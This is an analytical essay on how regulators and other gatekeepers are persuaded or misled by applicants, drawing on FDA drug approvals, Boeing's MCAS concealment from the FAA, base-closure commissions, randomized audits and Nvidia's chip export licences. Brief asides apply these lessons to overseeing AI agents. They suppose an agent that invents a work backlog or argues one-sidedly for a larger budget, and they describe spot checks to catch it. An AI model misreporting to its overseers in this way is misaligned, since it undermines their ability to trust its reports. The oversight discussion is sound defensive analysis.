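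Reder agreed that Purdue had given the FDA no studies showing reduced abuse, and said he believed somebody at the agency had added the sentence on their own initiative. Purdue maintains that Curtis Wright, the agency's medical reviewer for OxyContin, remembers it the same way. Neither man was a neutral witness. Purdue later hired Wright, and by 2003 he was an executive director there. He testified that year that he still thought addiction to OxyContin was rare. ProMarket traces that opinion to official guidelines that relied on a letter by Porter and Jick.

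This testimony shows that no studies of the tablets supported the sentence and that Wright later worked for the applicant. It does not establish who wrote the sentence or whether the prospect of a job affected his review. Carpenter and Moss would want evidence of intent before calling this capture. Kelsey thought it natural that the FDA lost staff to drug companies, because both needed the same skills. Shared skills reasonably explain most such moves, which makes an improper one hard to detect.

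Sales representatives and doctors later testified that the sentence was central to Purdue's marketing, according to Marketplace's article *How one sentence helped set off the opioid crisis*. Their testimony doesn't show how many prescriptions the sentence produced. Doctors might have acted as a second check, because patients needed a prescription to get the drug legally. But they needed independent information to do that, and on this point Purdue was repeating the FDA's label to many of them.

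By 2001 OxyContin's label had a prominent warning that the drug's abuse liability was similar to morphine's (*Exhibit 1031 OxyContin Label 2001*, 2001). Purdue later introduced a tablet that was harder to abuse. In 2013, more than seventeen years after approving OxyContin, the FDA concluded that the original tablet's benefits no longer outweighed its risks and refused to accept generic copies of it.

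### Aducanumab: working with the reviewers

Biogen's drug aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that clears amyloid beta, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 the company stopped two large trials because an interim analysis of their combined data predicted they would fail. Biogen then analysed the trials separately and found that patients on the high dose in one of them had declined more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial, which had an almost identical design, showed no such benefit.

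The FDA could examine results from nearly 3,300 patients, so it had far more to check than Kelsey did. Its staff disagreed about what the results meant. The House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce later spent 18 months investigating how the agency had handled that disagreement, and published their findings in *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022).

In May 2019 Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, discussed the trials with Biogen's head of research at a conference. In June the agency and the company agreed to analyse the data together. Over the next year their staff had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges. The agency did not record them all, and Biogen kept the minutes of the working meetings. The FDA's statisticians took part at first. In September 2019 one of them concluded that the evidence was not good enough. After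 the statisticians raised concerns, they were no longer invited to the working group.

This relationship was much friendlier than Merrell's with Kelsey, and probably more dangerous to the agency's judgement. People who have spent a year on a joint analysis have a stake in it, and in this case the main sceptics had stopped attending.

In November 2020 the FDA consulted a committee of outside experts. The agency and the applicant normally send such committees separate papers, but this time the FDA and Biogen wrote one together. The FDA had done this only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. FDA staff drafted one paragraph and asked Biogen to move it into the company's own section. The statisticians saw the paper two or three days before their comments were due. The arrangement resembled a delegated review, although the statisticians' own analysis still reached the committee in some form.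 None of the 11 experts recommended approval.

In April 2021 a council of FDA experts also gave unfavourable feedback. Three weeks later, the agency told Biogen it was considering accelerated approval instead, which lets a company rely on a substitute measure, such as a laboratory result, if that measure is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The substitute was the amount of amyloid plaque in the brain, which the drug clearly reduced. Dunn had told the outside committee that the agency was not using amyloid in this way, and the FDA's 2018 guidance stated that there was no sufficiently reliable evidence for doing so. The agency did not consult the committee or the council about the new route. It approved the drug on 7 June 2021, over the objection of its head of biostatistics, and three members of the outside committee resigned.

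Biogen always formally had the burden of proof, but after it failed to prove that the drug benefited patients, the FDA let it prove something easier. Biogen had until August 2029 to complete a trial showing that patients benefited, and it could sell the drug in the meantime. If the trial failed, the FDA would have to act to take the drug off the market.

It is hard to judge how much of this Biogen achieved by persuasion, because the FDA already seemed to want to approve the drug. The agency proposed the joint analysis, and Dunn thought that the successful trial might be "a home run". The FDA also suggested approving the drug for everyone with Alzheimer's, although the trials had covered only the early stages. Some of Biogen's own staff worried that such a broad label would damage the company's credibility, but the company decided not to object. Patient groups also campaigned, and Alzforum,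 a site covering Alzheimer's research, reports that one urged its members to write to the FDA.

### The case for approving it

In *Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease*, Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni (2021) defend the decision they helped make. They agree with the outside committee that the trials alone did not convincingly show a benefit. But they consider the evidence strongly suggestive, and they point out that accelerated approval exists for serious diseases with poor existing treatments, when some doubt remains. Earlier antibodies against amyloid had failed, but they had removed little or no plaque, and researchers had reported signs of benefit from newer ones that removed more. Many patients had told the agency they would accept the uncertainty. If the FDA had waited for another trial, some of them would have lost memory and independence that no later treatment could restore.

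The drug also carried safety risks. Brain scans showed swelling or small bleeds in 41% of patients who took it, compared with 10% on a placebo. The FDA officials considered this acceptable because most cases caused no symptoms and few were serious. The agency did not hide the remaining doubt about the benefit, which Cavazzoni acknowledged on the day of approval in *FDA’s Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease*.

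Their argument about plaque was reasonable, and later results from similar drugs were mixed. In September 2022 Biogen and its partner Eisai reported that lecanemab slowed decline in a trial of 1,795 people. Two months later, Roche's gantenerumab failed in two trials. Neither result shows whether aducanumab worked.

The defence of the procedure is weaker. An internal FDA review found the close contact with Biogen unusual but appropriate, given the need for treatments. That need does not explain why the agency avoided asking its advisers about the substitute measure. The review also concluded that the joint paper was a mistake when the agency's own offices disagreed. After Congress published its findings, the agency maintained that its officials had acted appropriately, according to Roll Call's *House report questions FDA's approval of Alzheimer's drug* (2022).

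### Medicare's separate decision

Approval allowed Biogen to sell aducanumab, but the company still needed insurers to pay for it. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year and estimated that annual revenue could reach $18 billion. It expected Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, to cover more than 85% of the target patients, and calculated that the drug could cost Medicare $12 billion in one year.

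Medicare had its own reasons to examine aducanumab closely, and both the trial results and the outside committee's verdict were public. In April 2022, Medicare decided to pay for the drug only for patients in approved studies. Less than a month later, Biogen told investors that it was eliminating most of the drug's commercial operation. Several large hospitals, private insurers and the Department of Veterans Affairs had already declined to use or cover the drug. It earned just $3 million in 2021, and Biogen later cut the price by half. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

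This is the clearest example of a second gate in the three cases. A year of work with the FDA's neuroscience office did little to help Biogen persuade the people who decided what Medicare would buy. They were also answering a different question from the FDA's, which was whether the drug was worth its price. A payer may turn down a useful drug because it is expensive, so their refusal does not prove that the FDA was wrong to allow its sale.

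### Reputation and the cost of caution

Carpenter thinks the FDA's main protection against persuasion is its concern for its own reputation. In *Reputation and Power*, he describes that reputation as both the chief source of the agency's power and a limit on it. He told the Harvard Gazette (*Peering into gearworks of FDA*, 2010) that the public believes the agency has kept people safe and generally gets things right. An agency that depends on this belief has a lot to lose by approving a dangerous drug, and no applicant can easily make up for that loss. *Regulating by Repute* presents the argument as a reason to trust regulators even though companies can capture them. Kelsey's refusal fits this argument well, and she received a presidential award in August 1962.

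The aducanumab case fits less well, because a concern for reputation can also make an agency hurry. Carpenter explains in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) that when the FDA nears a deadline, investors, analysts and patient groups start to weigh in, and staff want to avoid their criticism. Whether a concern for reputation speeds up or slows down a decision therefore depends on whose opinion worries the agency most. Patient groups wanted aducanumab approved, while the doctors who doubted it objected much more loudly after the decision.

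Other readers of Carpenter doubt that reputation has made drug regulation better. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy* treats his history as a story of regulators extending their own power. In *Regulator Status*, the economist Robin Hanson complains that Carpenter avoids asking whether American drug regulation is too strong or too weak. An agency that wants to protect its name has more reason to fear approving a dangerous drug than delaying a good one, because newspapers can photograph the victims of a dangerous drug, while the people a delayed drug would have saved are usually impossible to identify. After 1962 the FDA had to weigh these two risks, and it chose to emphasise checks before sale. The trials this required were expensive, and *Orphans in the Market* dates the idea of "orphaned" drugs to this period.

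Delay harms patients more with some drugs than with others. Americans who could not buy thalidomide in 1961 had other sleeping pills, though these were more dangerous in an overdose. People with early Alzheimer's disease in 2021 had no approved drug that slowed it. A lower standard of proof for them is defensible, and Congress had provided one in accelerated approval. The FDA had listed accelerated approval as an option at its meeting with Biogen in June 2019, so it had almost two years to ask its advisers whether plaque was a good enough measure. It seriously considered this option only after aducanumab had fallen short of the higher standard.

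## The Boeing 737 MAX: approval work handed to the applicant

Some employees of American aircraft makers officially act for their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Biogen's staff never had the FDA's authority, although the company worked closely with the agency. The FAA must approve a new airliner before American airlines can fly it, and it lets manufacturers do much of the checking. In March 2017 it approved the 737 MAX, the latest version of an aircraft that Boeing had been selling for half a century. Two 737 MAXs crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

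### Who does the checking

The Organization Designation Authorization programme lets a company do certification work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's unit as an independent group within the company that represents the agency. Its members, known as authorised representatives, are Boeing employees who check whether the company's designs meet the FAA's requirements. Some can also certify that a finished aircraft is safe to fly.

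The FAA has practical reasons for the arrangement. The engineers who built a new flight-control system usually understand it best, and a regulator would struggle to hire equally knowledgeable staff for every part of an airliner. Having FAA staff check every routine item would also slow approvals and leave them less time for unusual problems. When the FAA (2025) returned some of Boeing's powers, it said this would let more inspectors watch critical stages of assembly.

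### What the FAA knew about MCAS

Boeing began developing the MAX in 2011 to compete with a new, more efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines saved fuel but made the nose tend to pitch up in a tight, high-speed corkscrew turn. Airline pilots would not normally fly such a turn, but the FAA could refuse to approve an aircraft that handled badly in one. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

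The FAA split two decisions about the MAX between groups with different staff and managers. One group judged whether the aircraft was airworthy. The other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots of the previous 737 would need, on a scale from Level A to Level E. Pilots could complete Level B in a few hours on a tablet, while Level D generally meant sessions in a full-flight simulator. Boeing was determined to keep the requirement at Level B or below, because cheap training gave airlines that already flew the 737 a reason not to switch to Airbus.

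According to the account Boeing accepted in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, its staff told the FAA's training group in June 2015 that MCAS could activate only during a high-speed turn. Boeing later extended the system's range from Mach 0.6–0.8 down to Mach 0.2 (a fifth of the speed of sound), so it could also activate at the low speeds of take-off and landing. The company told the FAA's airworthiness group about this change but not the training group.

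In August 2016 the training group provisionally settled on Level B, partly because it still believed MCAS was confined to the high-speed turn. Three months later, Boeing's chief technical pilot was flying the MAX in a simulator when MCAS activated at low speed. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told the two of them.

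A senior engineer confirmed that MCAS now had a wider range. When an FAA employee asked about the simulator session, the chief technical pilot did not mention what he had found. Two days after the session, the training group emailed Boeing a draft of its report. Boeing's edits included deleting a reference to MCAS, on the grounds that the system worked only outside normal flight. The chief technical pilot asked again for the deletion in January 2017, and the group agreed.

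The final report, published in July 2017, required only Level B training and did not mention MCAS. Boeing had to put the report's information about the aircraft's systems into its manuals and training materials, so these left out MCAS too. Pilots at U.S. airlines flew the MAX without reading about a system that could push the nose down by itself. The training group learned of MCAS's wider range only after the first crash.

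### Deception and dependence

Boeing admitted that the chief technical pilot and his colleague had intentionally concealed the change to protect the Level B decision. In 2014 the chief technical pilot had written that if Boeing lost Level B, he would get the blame for costing the company tens of millions of dollars. However, a jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022.

According to Boeing, the training group was misinformed before anyone set out to deceive it. It had made its provisional decision using outdated information, three months before the two pilots discovered the change. The FAA relied on the pilots for information, and the pilots relied on Boeing's engineers. The FAA's airworthiness group had the right information all along, but evidently nobody there passed it on. An honest email in November 2016 would have corrected the mistake, but without one the FAA had no reliable way to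 catch it.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found problems that went well beyond two pilots. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it after an 18-month inquiry. It cites a 2013 email in which an authorised representative agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid stricter certification and more training. In 2016 a representative raised concerns within Boeing about what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data. Boeing did not change the design adequately, and the representative did not tell the FAA about the concerns.

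Both problems contributed to the crashes. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle at which the aircraft met the oncoming air. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in Indonesia, this sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. In an earlier Boeing simulator test, one of the company's own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, a delay the pilot called catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds, but no rule required Boeing to report the test.

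Honesty about training would therefore probably not have been enough to make the MAX safe. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a ruling in the later criminal case, attributed both crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS. The House investigators also blamed the design, Boeing's management and weak oversight, an explanation that fits the evidence better. The FAA's training group knew about the wider range after the first crash, yet the MAX kept flying for more than four months, until a second one crashed in Ethiopia.

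The committee's staff called the FAA's failure regulatory capture. Career officials had documented cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request. In a draft internal survey, 43% of the FAA employees who responded thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49% believed that safety concerns would not be addressed. The cases of overruled experts are better evidence of capture than the survey, which measured opinions about the agency after two crashes. The training group does not seem to have been captured, since Boeing would not have needed to deceive it if it had been.

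### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation can point to the safety record. Flying had become so much safer over the previous two decades that even the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought two such crashes extraordinary. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for approval work during much of that time. Manufacturers also have strong reasons to avoid crashes. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX after the second crash, and it still had not returned to service 18 months later.

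But flying became safer for many reasons, including better engines and pilot training, so the record shows only that delegation is compatible with safe aircraft. A company's interest in avoiding crashes may also barely influence an employee whose immediate task is to protect a training decision or meet a deadline.

A better argument for delegation is that ending it would not have prevented the mistake about training, because FAA employees made that decision themselves, using information from Boeing. Two years before the first crash, an authorised representative at Boeing noticed the danger of faulty sensor data. A government inspector working from the company's descriptions might never have thought of it. But the warning stayed within Boeing, which wanted the aircraft approved. This is a reason to keep such experts while making sure that their concerns reach the regulator.

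### The 2020 law and the powers returned since

Congress tried to do this in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020. The law requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without a command from the pilot. It forbids their managers from interfering with employees acting for the agency. The FAA also cannot delegate its findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. If this rule had applied to MCAS, the FAA would have had to examine the assumption that pilots could cope with a malfunction.

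Boeing's next two versions of the MAX faced closer scrutiny. The FAA approved the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026, after almost a decade of review (FAA, 2026). The agency itself did, or directly reviewed, much of the work on flight controls, human factors and crew alerts. It also required changes to the flight-control software and a redesigned engine anti-ice system. It approved the MAX 10 in October, according to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026).

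Separately, the FAA had taken back the final check on each aircraft leaving the factory. It did so for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of poor production quality. In September 2025 it began to share the work with Boeing again, the two issuing airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. Over eight months the FAA saw comparable findings in Boeing's weeks and its own, and in July 2026 it gave the whole task back to Boeing.

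Alternating weeks with Boeing let the FAA compare the company's inspections with its own, which is better than trusting the company. But Boeing presumably knew which weeks were its own and could take extra care in them. Similar findings could also mean that both sets of inspectors missed the same faults.

Checks at the end of the production line would not have stopped MCAS, because they test whether an aircraft matches its approved design and is fit to fly, and the fault in MCAS was part of the approved design. The powers Boeing regained in 2026 therefore differ from those at issue in the two crashes. They are more relevant to the accident of January 2024, when a panel came off an Alaska Airlines MAX in mid-flight. The FAA responded by limiting MAX production. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the agency had raised the limit from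 38 aircraft a month to 47 by the summer of 2026.

The government now also wants faster approvals. In June 2026 the FAA proposed to speed up the certification of new airliners and bring its rules closer to Europe's (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA proposes to speed new commercial aircraft certifications*). In October the transportation secretary complained of long approval times and foreign competition (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification*). Faster approval leaves less time to discover that a design has changed, though it need not mean weaker checks. The transportation department's inspector general is less confident about the current checks and has opened an audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers (Focal News, 2026, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*).

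### How the criminal case ended

The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to defer the prosecution if Boeing paid just over $2.5 billion and improved its controls against fraud. According to the timeline in the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, prosecutors concluded in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to put an adequate compliance programme in place. The two sides then negotiated a plea deal, which the judge rejected that December.

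In May 2025 the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute Boeing, which had admitted misleading its regulator. The company would pay or invest another $1.1 billion, and Fortune (2025) reports that it could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor.

Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026) but said he had no authority to reject it. Victims' families appealed, and in March 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that it could not review the merits of the dismissal. In May it refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026). Boeing had paid heavily by then, but it never faced a trial over what it told the FAA.

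### When a gatekeeper cannot test a claim alone

Putting the burden of proof on the applicant protects gatekeepers only when they have some reason for doubt. The training group could have insisted on more training if it had doubted Boeing's description of MCAS, but its information came from Boeing's briefings. Kelsey, by contrast, had read a letter in a medical journal about nerve damage, and Medicare could examine published trial results. The training group's provisional approval also assumed that the aircraft's systems would not change significantly, and the group relied on Boeing to report any change.

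The group could have protected itself without knowing as much as Boeing's engineers. The chief technical pilot discovered the wider range in a single simulator session, and an FAA pilot flying the same simulator at low speed might have found it too. Calling the agency's airworthiness group would have been even easier. A manager deciding on an AI agent's cloud budget is in a similar position if her only evidence of a backlog is the agent's report. She can check the job queue herself without understanding the analysis, and she should check it again on the day she signs, in case it has changed since the agent first asked.

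## Military base closures and random audits: two designs meant to resist pleading

The FAA's training group could have checked Boeing's account of MCAS, but it was not required to. Some governments have tried to depend less on officials' alertness by changing the rules under which people plead with them. The US Congress gave up its power to spare individual military bases from closure. Brazil chose which municipalities to audit by public lottery, so mayors could not persuade officials to leave theirs out.

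### Why Congress could hardly close a base

For most of American history, presidents opened and closed military bases with little interference. They closed many Second World War sites in the 1960s and 1970s, and Congress reacted in 1977 with a law that all but stopped closures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*, the Defense Department had to complete a long assessment, report to Congress and wait before it could close any sizeable base. Opponents could cause further delay by challenging the assessment in court. No major base closed in the 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* (2004), even though the armed forces began to shrink late in the decade.

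A base supports jobs in one district, while the savings from closing it are spread over every taxpayer. The district's representative will fight hard to keep it, and few colleagues have much reason to oppose her. They may also want her help when their own bases are threatened. Congress can therefore end up keeping every base even when most members want fewer.

### One list, accepted or rejected whole

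In October 1988 Congress authorised a different procedure, which it revised in 1990 and used five times in all. In its later form, the Secretary of Defense draws up a list of bases to close or reorganise, using published criteria and a long-term plan for the size of the forces. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checks the data. An independent commission then holds public hearings, visits bases and may change the list. The President either accepts the commission's list or sends it back. If he accepts it, Congress has 45 days to reject the whole list; otherwise the closures go ahead.

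Congress cannot amend the base closure list. Roll Call's *Who Made Who* (2015) explains that this rule was meant to stop any state from gaining an advantage through influence in Congress or better lobbying.

Suppose a legislature has 100 members, ten of whom each have a base on the closure list. If members could amend the list, each of the ten would ask for one exemption and offer to support the others' requests in return. A colleague with no base on the list would lose little by agreeing to any single exemption and would gain a favour. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the ten need 41 more votes to reject the whole list, and each of those 41 members would give up the savings from ten closures to help one friend. Even an excellent argument for sparing one base gives them no reason to keep the other nine open.

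The deadline also works against the people pleading. Merrell needed only for the FDA not to respond, whereas a member of Congress who wants to save a base has to get both chambers to pass a resolution. The President can normally veto that resolution, and he has just approved the list.

People can still plead with the Defense Department and the commission before the list reaches Congress, but the rules limit what they can usefully argue. For the 2005 round, Congress made military value the main criterion and the economic effect on nearby communities a lesser one. According to GAO's *Military Bases* (2018), the commission could change a recommendation if it found that the Secretary of Defense had departed substantially from the criteria and the plan for the forces. A town that wanted to keep its base therefore had to show that the Secretary had made a serious mistake, and hardship alone was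 a weak case.

It is unclear how well this kept politics out of the lists. The Secretary of Defense appointed the first commission, and the Congressional Research Service records complaints that the commission chose bases for partisan reasons. For later rounds, the President appointed the commissioners with the Senate's consent. Complaints are weak evidence, because people who lose a base will suspect politics whether or not it played a part. A better test would compare bases of similar military value and check whether those with powerful representatives survived more often. That comparison would still miss any political influence on how the armed services scored military value.

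### Closures, savings and the refusal to repeat them

The procedure did close bases. The Heritage Foundation's *Beyond BRAC* counts 16 major closures in 1988, 26 in 1991, 28 in 1993 and 27 in 1995. For 2005 it counts 33, but GAO counts 23, plus 24 major bases that the department reorganised. There had been no major closures in the decade before 1988, so these numbers are good evidence that the new rules broke the deadlock, although the end of the Cold War also made closures easier to justify.

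The savings are less certain. *Military Base Closures* (Lockwood, 2002) reports that the Defense Department put net savings from the first four rounds at about $15.5 billion. The department later claimed that all five rounds together were saving $12 billion a year. But GAO had found in 1998 that the department had only estimates, because data on actual savings did not exist. According to Government Executive's *GAO questions base closure savings* (1998), those estimates left out $2.4 billion of environmental clean-up.

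The Congressional Research Service reports that the cost of carrying out the 2005 round rose from $21 billion to $35.1 billion, mainly because of construction that was not in the original plans. The department had wanted to reorganise the forces as well as save money, and an assistant secretary later acknowledged that it had deliberately used the round to renew its buildings. It had also combined several closures in single recommendations, which made the cost of each closure hard to see.

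An all-or-nothing vote made this easier, because it stops members of Congress from striking out a project that wastes money as well as from rescuing a base that should close. The rule took power away from those pleading for particular bases and gave much of it to the department that wrote the first draft of the list. A manager who agrees to consider an AI agent's requests only as a package would make the same trade, because the manager could no longer reject one bad request and approve the rest.

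Restricting contact with decision-makers can also shut out useful information. Army officials at Fort Knox told GAO that the base's spare buildings were unsuitable for a command due to move there, but that they had no way to tell the decision-makers. The department ended up constructing a new building and spending about $55 million more than it had estimated. GAO blamed poor communication rather than the ban on amendments, but any procedure that limits lobbyists' access to decision-makers risks the same mistake.

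The department asked for another round every year from 2013 to 2017. Congress refused each time and regularly wrote bans on a new round into its defence bills. In 2017 the department estimated that 19% of its base capacity was surplus, but its method was based on the forces of 1989 and GAO had pointed out the method's limitations. The design's weak point is that Congress has to authorise each round, so members can protect their own bases by voting against having a list at all. They also had respectable reasons to refuse, because the last round had cost $14 billion more than planned and the department had generally not measured whether that round met its goals.

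In 2018 Congress offered a voluntary alternative that let governors propose closing bases in their own states, but none had done so by April 2019.

### Village roads in Indonesia

A closure commission suits a few large decisions that come up once or twice in a decade. But most gatekeepers approve many small requests and can find out only later whether the applicant told the truth. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested whether the prospect of an audit would keep such applicants honest.

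The experiment covered 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 from a national programme funded by a World Bank loan. Government auditors normally visited about 4% of projects. Olken arranged for officials in randomly chosen areas to be told that auditors would certainly come and would read their findings aloud at a village meeting. The officials heard this after they had won the money but before they started building.

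To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to every village, whether or not it faced a certain audit. They dug ten small holes in each road to estimate how much material it contained, asked suppliers about prices and asked workers about wages. They also built four short test roads to learn how much sand and rock normally disappears during honest construction. Olken then compared the cost that each village had reported with the engineers' estimate:

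$$\text{missing spending} = \ln(\text{reported cost}) - \ln(\text{estimated cost})$$

A village that reported $8,000 for a road worth $6,000 would score 0.29, or roughly 29%. The average score was 27.7% in villages with the usual small chance of an audit and 19.2% in those that expected one. Olken estimates a fall of about eight percentage points across several versions of the analysis, though one version gives only five. The threat of an audit seems to have been enough to cause the fall, because villages that auditors had visited during construction did no better than those still waiting for a visit.

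Nearly a fifth of the money was still missing where an audit was certain. Suppose an official can steal an amount $g$, the chance of an audit is $p$, the chance that the audit produces usable proof is $q$, and the penalty is worth $F$ to him. Leaving conscience aside, he will steal if

$$g > p \times q \times F$$

Olken raised $p$ to 1 but could do little to change $q$. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly things like missing receipts, which would rarely support a prosecution. The penalty also mattered, and missing spending fell most where the village head faced re-election within two years.

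Some officials may also have switched to a benefit that the auditors did not examine. In villages expecting an audit, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. Olken thinks this was probably favouritism replacing theft, but project heads may also have hired relatives because they trusted them to do a good job.

### Villagers as gatekeepers

Each village already had a gatekeeper, a public meeting that had to approve the accounts before the programme paid the next of its three instalments. But only 30 to 50 people usually came, most of them from the village elite. Olken tried to strengthen these meetings by sending hundreds of invitations in some villages and adding anonymous comment forms in others.

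The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but missing spending fell by only two or three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Missing spending on labour fell by at least 14 percentage points, but the invitations had no effect on missing materials, which made up far more of the cost. Villagers had more reason to protect their wages, which they could hope to get back, than to object to missing gravel, because they would share that benefit with everyone who uses the road.

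The comment forms worked better when schools distributed them than when neighbourhood heads did. The heads apparently gave them to people who liked the project, and the comments were more favourable even though more money was missing. An applicant who can choose the referees may not need to persuade the gatekeeper.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) builds on Olken's experiment and argues that the average effect of greater participation understates its effect in some villages. It finds that participation substantially reduced missing spending in villages that were not certain to be audited, but that the effect disappeared where an audit was certain. If this is right, people check less carefully when they expect somebody else to check, so adding a second gatekeeper may make the first less thorough.

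### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal comptroller began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits. Each took a team of 10 to 15 people a week or two. The teams inspected a random selection of projects and could not add others on their own initiative. The comptroller published the reports and sent them to the police and prosecutors.

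The lottery sometimes picked the same municipality twice, so Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, could compare municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. Chance had decided which municipalities were in each group. Those audited before had about 8% fewer acts of corruption, but just as much ordinary mismanagement.

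This figure isn't directly comparable with the much larger Indonesian result, where missing spending fell by about 30% of its original level. Olken compared a certain audit with an unlikely one. In Brazil both groups faced the same odds of a future audit, so the 8% reflects only the effect of having already been audited. It excludes any effect the lottery had on mayors whom the auditors had never visited. There probably was some, because Avis and colleagues also found that in places with a local AM radio station, where mayors could hear about audits nearby, each additional audited neighbour was associated with 7.5% less corruption.

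An audit might reduce corruption because voters remove dishonest mayors, because mayors fear the voters, or because they fear the courts. The researchers favour the last explanation. An earlier audit raised the chance of a police crackdown or a conviction by about 20%, though from a low base. Second-term mayors, who could not stand again, did not respond noticeably less than first-term mayors. In the researchers' model, fear of legal and similar penalties explains 72% of the fall in corruption. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, and the simpler comparisons are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable role for voters.

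The study counts irregularities that auditors found, so a mayor who had learned to hide theft would look like one who had stopped stealing. The researchers looked for signs of this, such as a shift towards other kinds of fraud or towards spending that auditors examined less. They found none, but they do not claim to have ruled it out.

Both studies are about theft and fraud, which leave something to measure, such as whether a road contains the rocks that the village paid for. Many arguments can't be checked this way. A random check could have exposed the wrong description of MCAS, but no audit could have settled whether a reduction in plaque was a good enough reason to approve aducanumab. Similarly, spot checks would catch an AI agent that invents a backlog, but not one that reports a real backlog and makes a one-sided case for a bigger budget. Brazilian mayors could also lose their careers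 and their liberty. An agent has neither, so a penalty would have to affect its principal or its access to resources.

### Auditors who depend on the applicant

Audits also fail if applicants can influence the auditors. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, whom they chose and paid. To prevent abuse, an auditor could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw an auditor's licence for filing false reports.

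These rules achieved little. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues had independent engineers repeat the auditors' measurements. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a dangerous air pollutant, but the engineers found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Many auditors had probably not taken all the measurements, since plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, and an honest one at a typical textile plant would have cost around $800.

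The researchers and the state regulator then changed the arrangement for about half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, and in the second year the most accurate auditors earned more. Auditors working under these rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better auditors. The plants under the new system also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest cut it most.

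The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them all together. They argue that the changes support one another. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep attracting business despite the repeat visits. Those visits also came without warning, unlike the FAA's alternate weeks with Boeing. A firm that uses software to review its AI agents' spending requests should take the same precautions. Someone outside the team that runs the agents should choose the software, and a person should recheck a random share of its approvals without warning.

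## Nvidia and the licences to sell AI chips to China

The resource in this case is compute, in the form of AI chips. US officials use their judgement to decide which of these chips American companies may sell to China, and the President can overrule them. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, has asked officials for years to allow more sales. Between April 2025 and December 2026, the government blocked sales of one Nvidia chip, then allowed them, allowed sales of a much faster chip, and then tightened the rules on several other routes to China.

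### Who decides

An export licence is the government's permission to send a product to a buyer abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides whether to grant licences for AI chips. BIS consults the departments of State, Defense and Energy, and disputes between them can go up through a series of committees to the President. A department that doesn't answer within 30 days counts as having no objection to Commerce's decision, so a failure to answer weakens this check, much as it once weakened the FDA's.

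Congress wrote the law behind these powers and can change it, but it has left individual decisions to the executive. The four departments have different concerns, but they all answer to the President, so they can act as a second check on Nvidia only when he has no strong view of his own.

### From a ban to a share of the revenue

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to be slow enough to stay within the American export limits of the time. The Trump administration halted its export in April 2025 by requiring a licence. Three months later, the administration assured Nvidia that shipments could resume, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had met Trump a few days earlier.

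In August 2025 Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had negotiated it down. Argument may have played a part in July, but the August deal exchanged revenue for licences. This was legally awkward because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

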